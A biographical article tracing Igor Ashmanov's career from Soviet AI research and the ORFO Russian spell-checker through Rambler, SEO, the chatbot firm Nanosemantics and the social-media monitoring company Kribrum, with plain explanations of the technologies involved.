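# Igor Ashmanov: a career from Soviet AI research to Russian internet business and public office

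## Algebra, Soviet AI research and the ORFO spell-checker, to 1995

Igor Ashmanov, born in Moscow in 1962, is a Russian software developer and internet entrepreneur who trained as a mathematician. He wrote language software in the last years of the Soviet Union and went into the search and marketing business in the 2000s. He later took on public roles, including a seat on the Russian president's Human Rights Council, an advisory body whose members the president appoints. The European Union sanctioned him in 2023.

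### Group theory at Moscow State University

Ashmanov's mother and grandmother had both graduated from Moscow State University's Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics, and his father, Stanislav, taught at the university from 1970. Stanislav made his career in mathematical economics but started in algebra. His 1971 thesis was on operations on groups, according to his faculty's biographical page, *Профессор кафедры ИО*. Igor also studied at the Faculty of Mechanics and Mathematics, where he specialised in abstract algebra and graduated in 1983. His graduation thesis dealt with aspherical presentations of groups and a problem of the English algebraist Philip Hall.

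In a later, related paper, *Abelian and central extensions of aspherical groups*, Ashmanov and Ol'shanskiĭ (1985) studied what happens when one loosens the rules that define a group. A group is a collection of moves that one can combine and undo. Algebraists often describe one by naming a few basic moves, say *a* and *b*, and listing the combinations, called relators, that count as doing nothing. For example, let *a* be a step east and *b* a step north, and let the single relator be "east, north, west, south". Declaring that this loop does nothing gives the group of moves on a flat grid, where the order of the steps makes no difference.

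A looser rule lets the loop differ from nothing, provided it commutes with every other move, meaning that it can be performed before or after them with the same result. This gives a bigger group, called a central extension of the original, which collapses back to the grid when the loop is set equal to nothing. In this example, the extension also records the area enclosed by any closed path, which the grid does not. An abelian extension requires only that the relators and their shifted copies commute with one another, not necessarily with everything else.

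"Aspherical" means, roughly, that the relators have no hidden dependencies. If each relator is drawn as a tile, a hidden dependency corresponds to a way of covering a sphere with tiles that do not simply cancel in pairs. An aspherical presentation allows no such covering, so every relator contributes an independent counter to the central extension, which makes these extensions unusually easy to describe. Two decades later, after Ashmanov had moved on from the subject, Kulikova (2005) studied the same construction for a wider class of groups in *On relatively aspherical presentations and their central extensions*.

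The Russian mathematical index Math-Net.Ru lists only the 1985 article on its page *Ashmanov, Igor' Stanislavovich*. Ashmanov was a postgraduate in the algebra department from 1985 to 1987, but by then he also had a job in computing.

### The Computing Centre and Soviet AI

After graduating, Ashmanov joined the artificial intelligence department of the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre in Moscow as a trainee and became a research associate there in 1985. Dmitry Pospelov, one of the founders of Soviet AI research, headed the department.

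Soviet AI in those years relied mostly on rules and symbols written by hand. Researchers studied how to store knowledge in a machine, draw inferences from it, and get a computer to take part in a conversation. A series on AI published by Tartu State University in Estonia gives a fair idea of this agenda. *Диалоговые системы и представление знаний* (1981), or "Dialogue systems and knowledge representation", was followed by *Механизмы вывода и обработки знаний в системах понимания текста* (1983), on inference in text-understanding systems. Pospelov sat on the editorial board of the next two volumes. *Теория и практика создания систем искусственного интеллекта* (1985) opens with a paper on natural-language dialogue between people and computers, and *Модели диалога в системах искусственного интеллекта* (1987) is entirely about models of dialogue. Soviet AI also included fuzzy control, which steers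 a machine by graded rules such as "if it is rather hot, open the valve a little". Aleksey Averkin of the Computing Centre, whom All Andorra's *The world's first optoelectronic fuzzy controller was developed* profiles, worked in this area.

Ashmanov's own work at the Centre included a natural-language dialogue system and programs for economic calculation. *An effectively implementable model of inflective natural language morphology* (Gelbukh, 1995), a thesis from the following decade, describes the steps that language programs of this generation followed in whole or in part. The program turns the letters of the input into words, the words into phrases and the phrases into a meaning. It then works out a meaning for its reply and reverses the steps to produce letters on the screen. The program therefore has to recognise word forms in the first step and build them in the last. A Russian program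 that could not handle word forms would also fail at the steps in between, and Ashmanov spent the next eight years working on this problem. He returned to machine conversation only in 2005, with the company Nanosemantics.

### How a program checks Russian spelling

In 1987 Ashmanov joined the team building ORFO, a spell-checker for Russian. By then Western firms were selling dozens of such programs, nearly all for English. In *Проблемы автоматической коррекции текстов на флективных языках*, a Soviet-era survey of automatic text correction in inflected languages, Bolshakov explains why a Russian team could not simply copy them.

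Bolshakov describes three ways to catch a misspelling. A program can count how often each word occurs and show the rarest to a human reader, since errors tend to occur only once. It can look for pairs or triples of letters that the language does not allow, or it can look up every word in a dictionary. The third method had prevailed because it misses the fewest errors and raises the fewest false alarms.

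For English the dictionary can be a plain list. By Bolshakov's count an English noun or verb has at most four forms and an adjective at most three, so at a pinch one stores them all. "Dream" gives *dream*, *dreams*, *dream's* and *dreams'*. The Russian noun for a dream, мечта (*mechta*), changes its ending with its number and its case, that is, its role in the sentence. Yablonsky, in *Russian Morphology*, prints the full set:

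| Case | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|
| Nominative (subject) | мечта (*mechta*) | мечты (*mechty*) |
| Genitive ("of") | мечты (*mechty*) | none in use |
| Dative ("to") | мечте (*mechte*) | мечтам (*mechtam*) |
| Accusative (object) | мечту (*mechtu*) | мечты (*mechty*) |
| Instrumental ("by", "with") | мечтой or мечтою (*mechtoy*, *mechtoyu*) | мечтами (*mechtami*) |
| Prepositional ("about", "in") | мечте (*mechte*) | мечтах (*mechtakh*) |

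That makes nine different spellings, and adjectives and verbs have more forms than nouns. Gelbukh gives 12 forms for a typical noun, 40 for an adjective and 225 for a verb, but warns that they can be counted in different ways. *A big data approach towards sarcasm detection in Russian* (2023) gives much lower averages, about 12 for an adjective and 44 for a verb. Even on the lower figures, a list of Russian word forms is very long. Bolshakov reckoned that storing every form would take five to ten times as much memory, which he thought technically impossible on the machines of the day. The first microcomputers that had to run such programs had 64 to 128 kilobytes of memory and a floppy disk drive.

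The solution is to store each word once, as a stem, and to keep the endings separately. But Russian nouns don't all take the same endings. Gelbukh gives the examples of four short masculine nouns, стол (table), стул (chair), стог (haystack) and круг (circle). Their plurals are столы, стулья, стога and круги, with four different endings. The dictionary therefore assigns each stem to an inflection class, a group of stems that take the same endings, and a small table lists the endings for each class. Much of the linguistic groundwork already existed. Andrei Zaliznyak's grammatical dictionary of 1977 gives the inflection pattern of more than 100,000 Russian words, and many later programs are based on it, according to *A cognitive linguistic approach to analysis and correction of orthographic errors*.

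With stems, classes and endings in place, the check that Bolshakov describes goes as follows:

1. Cut one letter off the right-hand end of the word and see whether the piece is a possible Russian ending.
2. If it is, look for the remainder in the dictionary of stems.
3. If the remainder is there, see whether its class allows that ending.
4. If the class allows it, accept the word and stop. If any test fails, cut off one more letter and try again, until the remainder is too short to be a stem or the piece too long to be an ending.

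The program checks *mechtami* ("with dreams") by trying different endings. Cutting off *-i* leaves *mechtam*, which is not a stem. Cutting off *-mi* leaves *mechta*, which a dictionary may well list as the stem of the verb "to dream", but verbs of that class do not take *-mi*. Cutting off *-ami* leaves *mecht*, the stem of the noun, whose class does take *-ami*, so the program accepts the word. The third test, whether the stem and ending go together, also catches *mechtov*, a typical learner's mistake. The ending *-ov* exists, as in *stolov* ("of tables"), but the stem *mecht* does not take it.

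This is a simplified version of morphological analysis. Full analysis identifies a word's dictionary form and grammatical features from the form in the text, and it has to handle ambiguity. Bolshakov notes that the adjective form новым ("new") can be masculine instrumental, neuter instrumental or plural dative. A spelling checker can ignore this ambiguity because it only has to accept or reject the form.

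Russian does not always fit this scheme. Consonants change where stem and ending meet, as in сказать ("to say") and скажу ("I will say"). Bolshakov moves the cut a letter or two to the left, so that the unstable consonant counts as part of the ending, but this requires more classes. Some words also lack a form that their class predicts. *Mechta*, for example, has no genitive plural, so Yablonsky's model attaches a note to the word to block that form. Covering Russian completely takes about 120 classes of stems. Bolshakov settled for 40 of the most useful, partly because three numbers below 40 fit into two bytes of storage.

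A dictionary of only 20,000 stems covered more than 800,000 Russian word forms, or about 42 per stem, while the same method covered between five and six per stem in English. The Russian figure is high partly because Bolshakov's classes also include related words. For example, the stem of "grey" also covers "greyly" and "greyness".

Suggesting a correction is harder than finding an error. The program has to find real words close to the wrong one and, since there are often several, rank them. English spelling is so far from pronunciation that typists write what they hear, so an English checker does well to try similar-sounding words first. Russian spelling follows sound more closely, so a larger share of a Russian typist's errors are mechanical, such as hitting a neighbouring key, missing or doubling a letter, or typing two letters in the wrong order. Bolshakov therefore recommends ranking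 the candidates by a model of the keyboard. If someone types стпл, both стол ("table") and стал ("became") are one letter away, but on a Russian keyboard а is right beside п and о is not, so стал should come first. To speed up the search, Gelbukh had his program begin with the guesses that took the least time to check.

Bolshakov warned against letting a program make such changes on its own. No dictionary is complete, and a program will replace a surname missing from its dictionary with the nearest word listed there. Checkers of this kind also couldn't detect a correct form used in the wrong place, such as one case ending typed for another. Detecting those errors requires analysing the whole sentence, and programs that attempted this were still experimental when Bolshakov wrote.

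### ORFO, from the Computing Centre to Microsoft Office

Bolshakov and Gelbukh describe the method in general, so their exact classes and ranking rules may differ from ORFO's. The main source on ORFO itself is Ashmanov's 1995 thesis on the architecture and industrial implementation of applied linguistic systems, which describes the program's design and algorithms. That year he also gave a paper, "Grammar and Style Checker for Russian Texts", at the Dialogue workshop in Kazan. Yablonsky cites it among the practical, large-scale Russian analysers that had replaced the limited early ones. The title suggests how far the work had advanced, since Bolshakov had still considered grammar checking unready for industrial use.

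Accounts of Ashmanov's life disagree about which research degree his thesis earned him. Some call him a doctor of science, but Math-Net.Ru lists him as a candidate of technical sciences (1995). Math-Net.Ru is the better source because it is an academic index that uses the Russian titles. A candidate's degree is roughly equal to a PhD, and the Russian doctorate of sciences is a separate, higher degree. "Doctor" probably comes from a translation of his title into English.

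ORFO, like Ashmanov, came out of the Computing Centre. Its developer, Oleg Grigoriev, was a research fellow there from 1980 to 1989, then founded Informatic and ran it until 2010, according to *Oleg Grigoriev*, his staff page at FRC CSC, a Russian Academy of Sciences research centre. Biographies of Ashmanov usually date his arrival at Informatic to 1987, two years before Grigoriev's date for its founding. Most likely, he joined the team in 1987 and it became a company in 1989. Grigoriev's page also calls ORFO the first Russian spelling checker. It was certainly among the first, but Bolshakov mentions Russian correctors that already existed and draws on his own experience with one, so the claim is open to dispute.

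Ashmanov was responsible for the linguistic side of ORFO. He also directed other language products at Informatic, including an electronic dictionary called Context, a word-by-word translation program called Logos, a hyphenation system called Calligraph and a full-text search engine called Sphinx, as well as a matrix calculator called Jordan. The dictionary, the translator and the search engine all need the same morphological analysis as a spelling checker, so a company with a good morphological dictionary can sell it in several products. Gelbukh illustrates the need for this analysis with a warehouse database that has an entry for стол, "table". A program that compares only strings of letters will not match that entry to a report that the warehouse holds три стола, "three tables", because the noun has changed its ending.

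Around the time of the attempted coup of August 1991, most of ORFO's developers, including the team's leader, left for the United States. Ashmanov, then 29, stayed and took over the project. IBM licensed ORFO in 1992, and in 1994 Microsoft chose it for the Russian edition of Microsoft Office.

Microsoft's programs could accept a component of this kind. In Hardcore Software, a history of the company's products, a former manager of Microsoft Word recalls designing the interface that Microsoft applications used for spelling and other text checks. With such an interface, a supplier in Moscow could provide the Russian module without changes to the rest of Word.

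Microsoft licensed ORFO in 1995, although some accounts say it "acquired" the program. Russian Office included Informatic's modules from 1995 until the 2010 edition, which came without them. Informatic still owned the program throughout, so it could later publish ORFO 2016 under its own name. ORFO was also used in the translation software of the Russian firm PROMT and in the e-mail program The Bat!. Informatic later became a subsidiary of the marketing firm that Ashmanov founded in 2001.

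The licence brought Ashmanov's work to nearly everyone who wrote Russian in Microsoft Word. He left Informatic the same year to co-found MediaLingua, a publisher of electronic dictionaries.

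## Electronic dictionaries, Rambler and Ashmanov and Partners, from 1995

### MediaLingua and the MultiLex dictionaries

Ashmanov was chief executive of MediaLingua. The company acquired exclusive electronic rights to the dictionaries of the publisher Russky Yazyk ("Russian Language") and used them to make MultiLex, a family of bilingual dictionaries for computers.

With morphological analysis, an electronic dictionary can open the entry for *mechta* when the reader types an inflected form such as *mechtami*. It can also search the full text of its entries and find a phrase that appears under another word. Ashmanov already knew the linguistic side of this work from ORFO and Informatic's Context dictionary.

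MediaLingua's competitors included ABBYY, founded in Moscow in 1989, which had started out with English-Russian electronic dictionaries. *The ABBYY Lingvo Platform as a convenient tool for end users* (Kuzmina, 2010) describes a product that combines material from dictionary publishers with entries that users write themselves. Exclusive rights matter a good deal when a software firm gets its dictionary content from a publisher. A rival with an equally good program still could not sell it with Russky Yazyk's dictionaries.

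In 1999 MediaLingua's majority shareholder, Oleg Serebrennikov, decided to change the company's strategy, and Ashmanov, a co-founder, left. It is less clear what the new strategy was. In February 2000 Serebrennikov told the trade site AlgoNet that selling the whole business was not on the agenda for now, which suggests that he was at least considering selling part of it.

### Rambler around 2000

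Ashmanov went to Rambler, one of the best-known sites on the Russian internet. Dmitry Kryukov created its search engine, which opened to the public on 8 October 1996. RFE/RL's short documentary *The Rise And Fall Of Rambler* traces the site to a former Soviet research institute and describes it as the most popular in Russia in the 1990s. By 2000 it was a portal, a site that combines search, news and other services so that visitors have less reason to go elsewhere.

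Part of Rambler's influence came from Top100, which it opened in March 1997. According to Polyak (2024), who worked on web catalogues at the time, Top100 was the first ranking of Russian websites by traffic (*Субъективные заметки о поисковых системах*, "Subjective notes on search engines"). It used a counter, a small image that site owners placed on each page. Whenever a visitor opened the page, the browser fetched the image from the counter's server, which added one to the tally.

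By then, Rambler's search engine had a serious rival in Yandex. When Yandex presented its engine in September 1997, Polyak asked its chief editor, Elena Kolmanovskaya, how it differed from Rambler and Aport, another Russian engine. She answered that Yandex used morphological analysis, so a query would match a word whatever its case or conjugation. The Yandex team had bought an electronic copy of Zaliznyak's grammatical dictionary for this purpose. Ashmanov had spent twelve years on this kind of language processing when Rambler hired him in 1999.

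He started as head of software research and development and rose to the top management post in 2001. English-language sources call that post chief operating officer, chief executive or executive director. The Russian title was almost certainly *исполнительный директор* (*ispolnitelny direktor*), literally "executive director", the form used in The Moscow Times' *FMCG Buys 42% of Rambler*, a news report from the time of his departure. Rambler also had a president, Mikhail Khanov, so "chief operating officer" is a fair equivalent and "chief executive" overstates the job. His own firm's 2024 application for an industry award, *Заявка на премию RUWARD AWARD`24*, gives him the vaguer title "director of the Rambler portal" from 1999 to 2001, although he held the senior post for only the last few months of that period.

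During his time there, Rambler launched more than two dozen new services and replaced its search core, the part of a search engine that finds and orders results, with a new one called Rambler 2.0. The core keeps an index that lists the pages containing each word. For the query "oak table", it finds the pages listed under both words and sorts them to put the most useful first. A Russian engine also has to match the other grammatical forms of each word.

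Meanwhile, the investment bank First Mercantile Capital Group bought into Rambler, which a consortium of Orion Capital Advisors and Russkiye Fondy had wholly owned. A source at Rambler told The Moscow Times that the bank would get 42%, leaving the consortium with 58%. After late-night talks, the shareholders appointed Anton Nosik acting president. Nosik was a prominent internet businessman and had been a vice president of Rambler. Khanov lost his executive role. Ashmanov said he was leaving "to go nowhere" and would not comment on his reasons.

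Biographies say he left in May 2001. The newspaper's report must be slightly later, since it describes the end of May as past and a shareholders' meeting on 29 June as upcoming, so he may have stayed a few weeks longer.

### Why Rambler fell behind in search

Ashmanov later gave his reasons in a memoir, *Life Inside a Bubble* (*Жизнь внутри пузыря*), which became a bestseller. By his account, Rambler's ownership changed three times in the year and a half he spent there, and none of the new owners were interested in developing the search engine.

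This is one participant's account, and it is convenient for Ashmanov, who was in charge of the software and puts the blame on the shareholders. His account is also complicated by his own record there, since Rambler built and deployed a new search core during his time at the company, which means someone was paying for search.

Nosik said at the time that his main task was to make Rambler profitable and that he had no room for "projects conducted simply out of interest". He suggested that Ashmanov was unhappy with this new strategy. He also raised the possibility of leasing Google's search engine and of merging with Yandex, whose head, Arkady Volozh, had proposed a merger several times. Renting a search engine may well have been sensible for a company losing money, but Nosik's willingness to consider it supports Ashmanov's claim that the people taking over did not see Rambler's own engine as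 something they had to develop.

In The Moscow Times' *Rambler's Losses Grow as Market Share Drops*, Maxim Kazak, head of the research firm CNews Analytics, blamed Rambler's strategy of growing from a portal into a media holding with a television channel, which produced losses year after year. By the time Rambler returned to its core business, he said, its search competitors were ahead. His account agrees with the memoir on the main point, that Rambler neglected search. But the two dozen services launched in Ashmanov's time also took the company away from search, though less than the television channel did.

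Polyak attributes Yandex's lead partly to its steady work on search and partly to the failures of Rambler and Aport. His laboratory worked on Yandex's catalogue from 1999 to 2001, so he was close to the company. Still, he describes a striking contrast in ownership. Yandex took $5.28 million from its first investor, ru-Net Holdings, in 2000, and its managers refused every offer to sell the company. In 2001 its staff of about 60 moved into the Academy of Sciences' Computing Centre, where Ashmanov had begun his career. Yandex was covering its costs by 2002 and was Russia's most visited portal in 2003.

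Ashmanov's explanation holds up fairly well, at least as a description of where the owners' attention went, but it is less clear whether more committed owners would have saved Rambler's search. Yandex had been working on Russian morphology since before its launch in 1997, two years before Ashmanov joined Rambler.

The owners' approach did make money for some. Rambler sold for more than $230 million in 2004, according to RFE/RL, whose film puts the profits of Rambler's creator in the tens of thousands. On 23 June 2011, ten years after Nosik talked of leasing Google, Rambler switched its search to Yandex's engine. In announcing the deal, Yandex (2011) put Rambler's search audience at 4.2 million people, or 14% of Russian internet users, and its own share of Russian search traffic at 64.8%.

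### Spamtest

Ashmanov founded Ashmanov and Partners about a month after leaving Rambler, with almost no capital. Former Rambler colleagues joined him and later became shareholders. One of the firm's first products was Spamtest, a spam filter. The firm won a contract for it from the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab in 2001.

A spam filter of this type adds up points for signs of spam. It might give a message three points if the sender's address is on a blacklist and two for each phrase common in advertising, and block any message that reaches five. It is hard to set the points so that the filter stops most spam without blocking ordinary letters. Morphological analysis helps here too, because the words in a listed phrase may have different endings.

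The first version of Spamtest, for mail servers running Linux and FreeBSD, came out in 2002 together with a public service, Spamtest.ru. A year later the e-mail provider Mail.ru built the filter into its system. Other users included the mobile operators Beeline and MTS and the Moscow Interbank Currency Exchange. Kaspersky Lab bought the project in 2005 for an estimated $3 million, and it became known as Kaspersky Anti-Spam. Natalya Kaspersky, who then headed the company, had married Ashmanov in 2001.

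### Search engine optimisation

The firm's main business was search engine optimisation (SEO), changing websites so that search engines rank them higher. Ashmanov had moved from building a search engine to advising the owners of the sites it ranked.

SEO is possible because search engines rank results by rules that site owners can adapt to. Polyak explains that early engines ranked pages by how often the search word appeared on them, so owners could raise a site's position by repeating the word. Google's founders instead proposed PageRank, which treats a page as more important the more other pages link to it. This gave owners a reason to collect links, and some bought them.

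Suppose a furniture shop wants to sell more oak tables. The SEO specialist first lists the queries that likely buyers type, called a semantic core, and checks where the shop and its competitors rank for each one. The specialist then works on the site so that the search engine's robot can reach every page, each group of queries has a page that answers it, and the words of the query appear in that page's title and text. After that, the specialist looks for other sites that might link to the shop, waits for the engine to update its index, and checks the rankings again.

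Search companies do not publish their full ranking formulas and keep changing them, so an SEO firm has to infer from search results which factors affect ranking. Ashmanov and Partners lists a "laboratory of ranking factors" and a system called SeoRate among its tools. The basic method in such research is to collect the top results for many queries, measure each page's features, and see which features are associated with a high position.

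For example, take five pages that an engine ranks from first to fifth. Ordered by their number of incoming links, the same pages come second, first, third, fifth and fourth. The two rankings differ by 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1 places, and the squares of these differences add up to 4. A standard measure of agreement, Spearman's rank correlation, is then

1 − (6 × 4) / (5 × (5² − 1)) = 0.8

where 1 would mean identical orders and 0 no relation. A high figure across thousands of queries makes links a good candidate for a ranking factor. It doesn't prove that the engine counts them, because well-known sites tend to have many links and also many visitors, and the formula may depend on the visitors. If one runs the same queries through two engines, the figures also give an idea of how their rules differ.

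The firm later applied these methods to clients' reputations. In its award application, it promises to push negative pages completely out of search results within six to twelve months. Its staff study the top 20 results in Yandex and Google, then publish favourable material and build links to it so that unfavourable pages fall in the rankings. For RU-CENTER, a large domain registrar, the firm reports cutting the share of negative results by 8% in Yandex and 4% in Google.

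Ashmanov and Partners openly describes, as a selling point, how it writes some favourable mentions of clients to look as much as possible like real reviews and posts them from accounts with invented identities. Some of these reviews include a trivial fault to make readers trust them more. Customers who rely on them are misled about who wrote them.

### The firm's size and Ashmanov's wealth

Ashmanov and Partners says that it founded the Russian SEO market and leads it. It was among the first Russian companies to sell SEO, and it helped to train others in the trade. Ashmanov and Andrey Ivanov published an SEO textbook in 2006 that went through four editions, and the firm says its Optimization conference drew more than 700 people in 2023. Its claim to lead the market is harder to check. In 2011 the business magazine *Sekret Firmy* ("The Firm's Secret") credited the company with over 1,000 clients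 a month and 5–10% of Russian online marketing, a large share for one agency but far from dominance in a market that is broader than SEO.

Other figures come from different sources and do not form a consistent series. The investment group Finam, which owned 30% of the firm until 2013, estimated its turnover at $2.5 million in 2007. The ratings company Factus, using tax reports, put it at more than 300 million roubles for 2015. The firm had over 300 employees in 2017 and reported 250 in 2024. It also reports turnover of 90 million roubles for 2021, 80.5 million for 2022 and 100 million for 2023. The table with these sums counts only reputation projects, so they most likely cover that work alone and may not show a fall in total turnover since 2015.

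The firm set up the chatbot developer Nanosemantics in 2005 and co-founded the monitoring company Kribrum in 2010. In August 2010 it opened a joint company in Kyiv with the Ukrainian group Internet Invest. The joint company dropped Ashmanov's name in March 2014 and became Olshansky and Partners, reportedly to avoid association with his support for Russia's side in eastern Ukraine.

Estimates of Ashmanov's personal wealth vary widely. The magazine *Finans* put it at $50 million in both 2010 and 2011, in rankings of business families, so the figure may include his wife's assets. *Sekret Firmy* estimated $56 million in 2012 and $22 million in 2014, when he fell from 35th to 84th place on its list of Russian internet millionaires. These figures are rough guesses because his companies are private and have no share price.

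## Nanosemantics and Kribrum: chatbots and social media monitoring

Ashmanov founded Nanosemantics and Kribrum with his wife, Natalya Kasperskaya (often "Kaspersky" in English-language sources). In the 1990s she and her first husband, Yevgeny Kaspersky, had founded the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab. After their divorce she took control of a small business within Kaspersky Lab that made software to prevent corporate data leaks, and it grew into the InfoWatch group. InfoWatch has over 600 employees and 3,000 customers, many of them state bodies, according to IntelliNews' *Natalya Kasperskaya* (2026). Its revenue rose by more than half in 2024, to 3.9 billion roubles ($53 million). Kasperskaya also chairs Domestic Software, an association of more than 300 Russian IT companies, and has successfully lobbied the government against higher taxes on the industry.

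Software like InfoWatch's scans outgoing messages and files for confidential material, so it has to recognise a subject in Russian text however it is worded. The couple's two joint companies needed the same ability.

### Scripted chatbots

Nanosemantics, founded in 2005, made chatbots to answer customers' questions on business websites. Ashmanov named the chatbots "infs". The company's developers write the scripts in their own programming language, Dialog Language.

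A scripted chatbot works from a list of patterns, each paired with an answer that a person has written. For lost cards, a bank's bot might have a pattern that requires "lose", "mislay" or "steal", followed at some point by "card". When a customer types "I've lost both my cards", the program reduces the words to their dictionary forms, finds "lose" and "card", and displays the instructions for blocking a card. If several patterns fit, it can use the most specific one, and if none fits, it asks the customer to rephrase. A script can also store the subject of the last question, so that a customer who has just asked about a replacement card can type "how long will that take?" and get an answer about the card.

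This is much easier than what Soviet researchers attempted in the 1980s, because the program doesn't have to interpret sentences. But whoever writes the pattern has to anticipate the customer's wording. The pattern would not match "My wallet is gone", for example, even though the customer may have the same problem.

Amateurs could make such bots too. In 2009 Nanosemantics opened iii.ru, a free site where visitors created and trained more than 2.3 million infs over several years. Bots appealed to businesses because they could talk to many customers at once. One that promoted the Ford Kuga car in Russia held 47,774 conversations in two months, the longest lasting 3 hours and 10 minutes. Over the year-long campaign, 28.6% of the people who pre-ordered the car had talked to the bot. It may not have sold many cars, though, since people ready to order one were probably the most likely to explore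 the website. The company's other clients have included Sberbank, VTB, the mobile operators Beeline and MTS, and the Russian Ministry of Health.

### The move to neural networks

With a neural network, developers no longer have to foresee every wording. They collect example questions on each subject, and a training program adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until the network sorts the examples correctly. The network turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. "My wallet is gone" can therefore end up close to "I've lost my card", even though they share only the word "my".

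Nanosemantics kept its scripts when it added neural networks. DialogOS, its flagship product in the early 2020s, combines scenarios written in Dialog Language with pre-trained networks that interpret what the customer types or says. This combination suits a bank, because the network can recognise an unexpected question while the script limits the answer to wording the bank has approved. In 2021 the company presented its own speech recognition, which it advertised as over 82% accurate on noisy recordings. If that figure is per word, up to about one word in six could be wrong.

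The state funded some of Nanosemantics' work. In 2019 the National Technology Initiative, a government programme, put 300 million roubles (about $4.6 million) into SOVA, an open platform for voice assistants that the company helped to develop. In 2022 Nanosemantics won 32 million roubles in the programme's contest for software that checks school essays.

Nanosemantics also uses its own neural network library, PuzzleLib. Such libraries supply fast routines for multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. The routines have to suit the processor, and the popular Western libraries mainly target Intel and AMD processors and Nvidia's graphics chips. PuzzleLib also runs on Elbrus, a Russian processor design with its own instruction set, and on the Russian operating system Astra Linux, which makes it useful to customers who have to avoid foreign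 technology. The library also fits Ashmanov's interest in digital sovereignty, meaning a state's control over the networks, software and data used on its territory.

Ashmanov's son Stanislav, who shares his mathematician grandfather's name, runs Nanosemantics, and Ilya Ivanov handles business development. His Startup Village conference biography, *Ilya Ivanov*, describes him as an expert in neural networks and machine learning who also develops 3D avatars, and as a key developer of "Digital Zhirinovsky", a virtual double of the nationalist party leader Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who died in 2022. A talking double needs software to compose its sentences, a synthetic voice and a moving face. Nanosemantics had speech synthesis by 2022, and that April it held a contest with a Moscow university in which 17 teams wrote programs to imitate a particular person's voice.

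### How Kribrum follows a post

Kribrum monitors social media, automatically collecting and analysing public posts by topic, author and sentiment. EMIS's business profile, *Kribrum AO (Крибрум АО) (Russia)*, dates its incorporation to 23 November 2010. Ashmanov is its president. *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023), an investigation by the independent Russian outlet IStories, names Kasperskaya and Ashmanov as its owners. This may be a simplification, since EMIS lists four shareholdings, of 45%, 29%, 4% and 4%.

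Kribrum's 2020 description of its Public Search system and a confidential company information sheet explain much of the technology. Kribrum sent the sheet to the General Radio Frequency Centre, an arm of Roskomnadzor, the state internet regulator and censor. Hackers broke into the centre's network and leaked its files in 2022.

Suppose someone posts a rumour that a bank is about to freeze its customers' savings. Kribrum finds the post with a crawler, a program that reads web pages one after another. It runs separate crawlers for social networks, forums, blogs and other parts of the internet. Public Search covers only public posts and data that users have left open. In 2020 it collected about 95 million messages a day. The later information sheet gives 140 million messages and 40 million images a day, with full texts going back to 2014. Kribrum does not delete what it collects, so it presumably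 keeps the rumour even if the author takes the post down.

The system then attaches an author number to the post, creating a new one if it has no record of the account. The sheet lists 447 million accounts that write in Russian and other languages of the former Soviet Union, far more than the number of people who live there, so many must be second accounts, abandoned ones or bots. IStories reports that Kribrum processes 447 million accounts a day, but with 140 million messages a day, most of these accounts cannot be posting daily.

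Each author also gets a rating based on the size of their audience and how influential their readers are. This resembles Google's PageRank, with followers in place of links. If two people each have 100 followers, the one whose followers have larger audiences ranks higher, and a bank would want to answer that person's post first.

Public Search gives near-identical posts a common number and shows how many there are, so an analyst sees one rumour with 300 copies instead of 300 separate complaints. Kribrum.Pro, a fuller product that also covers print, television and radio, analyses the qualities of messages as well as their number. The simplest way to judge sentiment is to count favourable and unfavourable words near a bank's name, but this can score "the bank helped itself to my savings" as favourably as "the bank helped me". A neural network trained on posts that people have already labelled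 does better, though it can still misread sarcasm. At a presentation in 2015, Ashmanov said that Kribrum also analysed 19,000 media outlets and classed them as "liberal", "neutral" or "patriotic", according to IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026).

Finally, Kribrum maps how the rumour spread. It draws each account as a point and each share as a line, then looks for the accounts through which most of the shares passed. The sheet distinguishes organic spread from planted stories, attacks and organised campaigns. Timing and personal ties are the obvious clues. If 200 accounts with no visible connection post the same text within two minutes, someone has probably organised them, whereas a story that friends pass to one another over a day or two is probably spreading organically. A system like this should catch the favourable reviews that Ashmanov's marketing firm posts under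 invented identities.

### Profiles and risk flags

Besides counting complaints about a bank, Kribrum records likes, reposts, friends and group memberships and uses them to build a "socio-psychological portrait" of every account, according to the information sheet. It also automatically flags signs of risks such as extremist activity, mass unrest and intent to break the law.

Even a very accurate program would do poorly at this last task, because so few people are planning a crime. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to such a person, and that the software catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. Among 447 million accounts, it would correctly flag about 40,000 and wrongly flag about 4.5 million, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to someone planning a crime.

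The Radio Frequency Centre's tests of its own software in January 2022 give some idea of how accurate such monitoring is. Human checkers confirmed 72% of the cases its neural network flagged as text about drugs, but only 14% of those it flagged as material about the Islamic State. A plain keyword dictionary did better on Islamic State material, at 27%. Kribrum's software may be more accurate, but an investigator who treats such flags as more than a reason to look further will suspect many innocent people.

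### Customers and the 2022 grant

In its sheet, Kribrum claims long experience with government bodies, security agencies and large companies, but names none. The best evidence about particular state customers comes from leaks.

The Radio Frequency Centre's staff were checking Instagram, Facebook, Twitter, TikTok and Telegram by hand. IStories found that Roskomnadzor planned to automate this by signing a contract with Kribrum from June 2022. Kribrum's commercial offer was 21 million roubles a year. It is not clear from the plan or the offer whether the contract went ahead.

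The evidence is somewhat stronger for the Second Service, the unit of the FSB state security service that is responsible for suppressing the opposition. Its officers compile daily news digests, and IStories obtained those dated January 2024 to June 2025 after hackers breached Mikord, a contractor. IStories reports that the digests drew on more than 1,000 sources and contain several references indicating that the unit already used Kribrum to search and filter news. Mikord was building a system called Pauk ("Spider"), probably as an in-house replacement, but work on it stopped in autumn 2025. Meduza's *The Russian ‘counterterrorism’ unit behind Alexei Navalny’s poisoning* (2026) says that the Second Service "most likely" uses Kribrum, but it summarises IStories' findings and so is not independent confirmation. Neither article includes a reply from Kribrum.

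In May 2026, the business outlet The Bell reported that Kasperskaya had met officers of the Second Service in late April about the ban on VPNs, which people use to get around internet blocks, according to Meduza's *Kaspersky Lab co-founder says FSB unit overseeing internet blocking has no idea* (2026). She denied that the meeting took place. A month earlier, she had publicly blamed Roskomnadzor for internet failures, then apologised to it.

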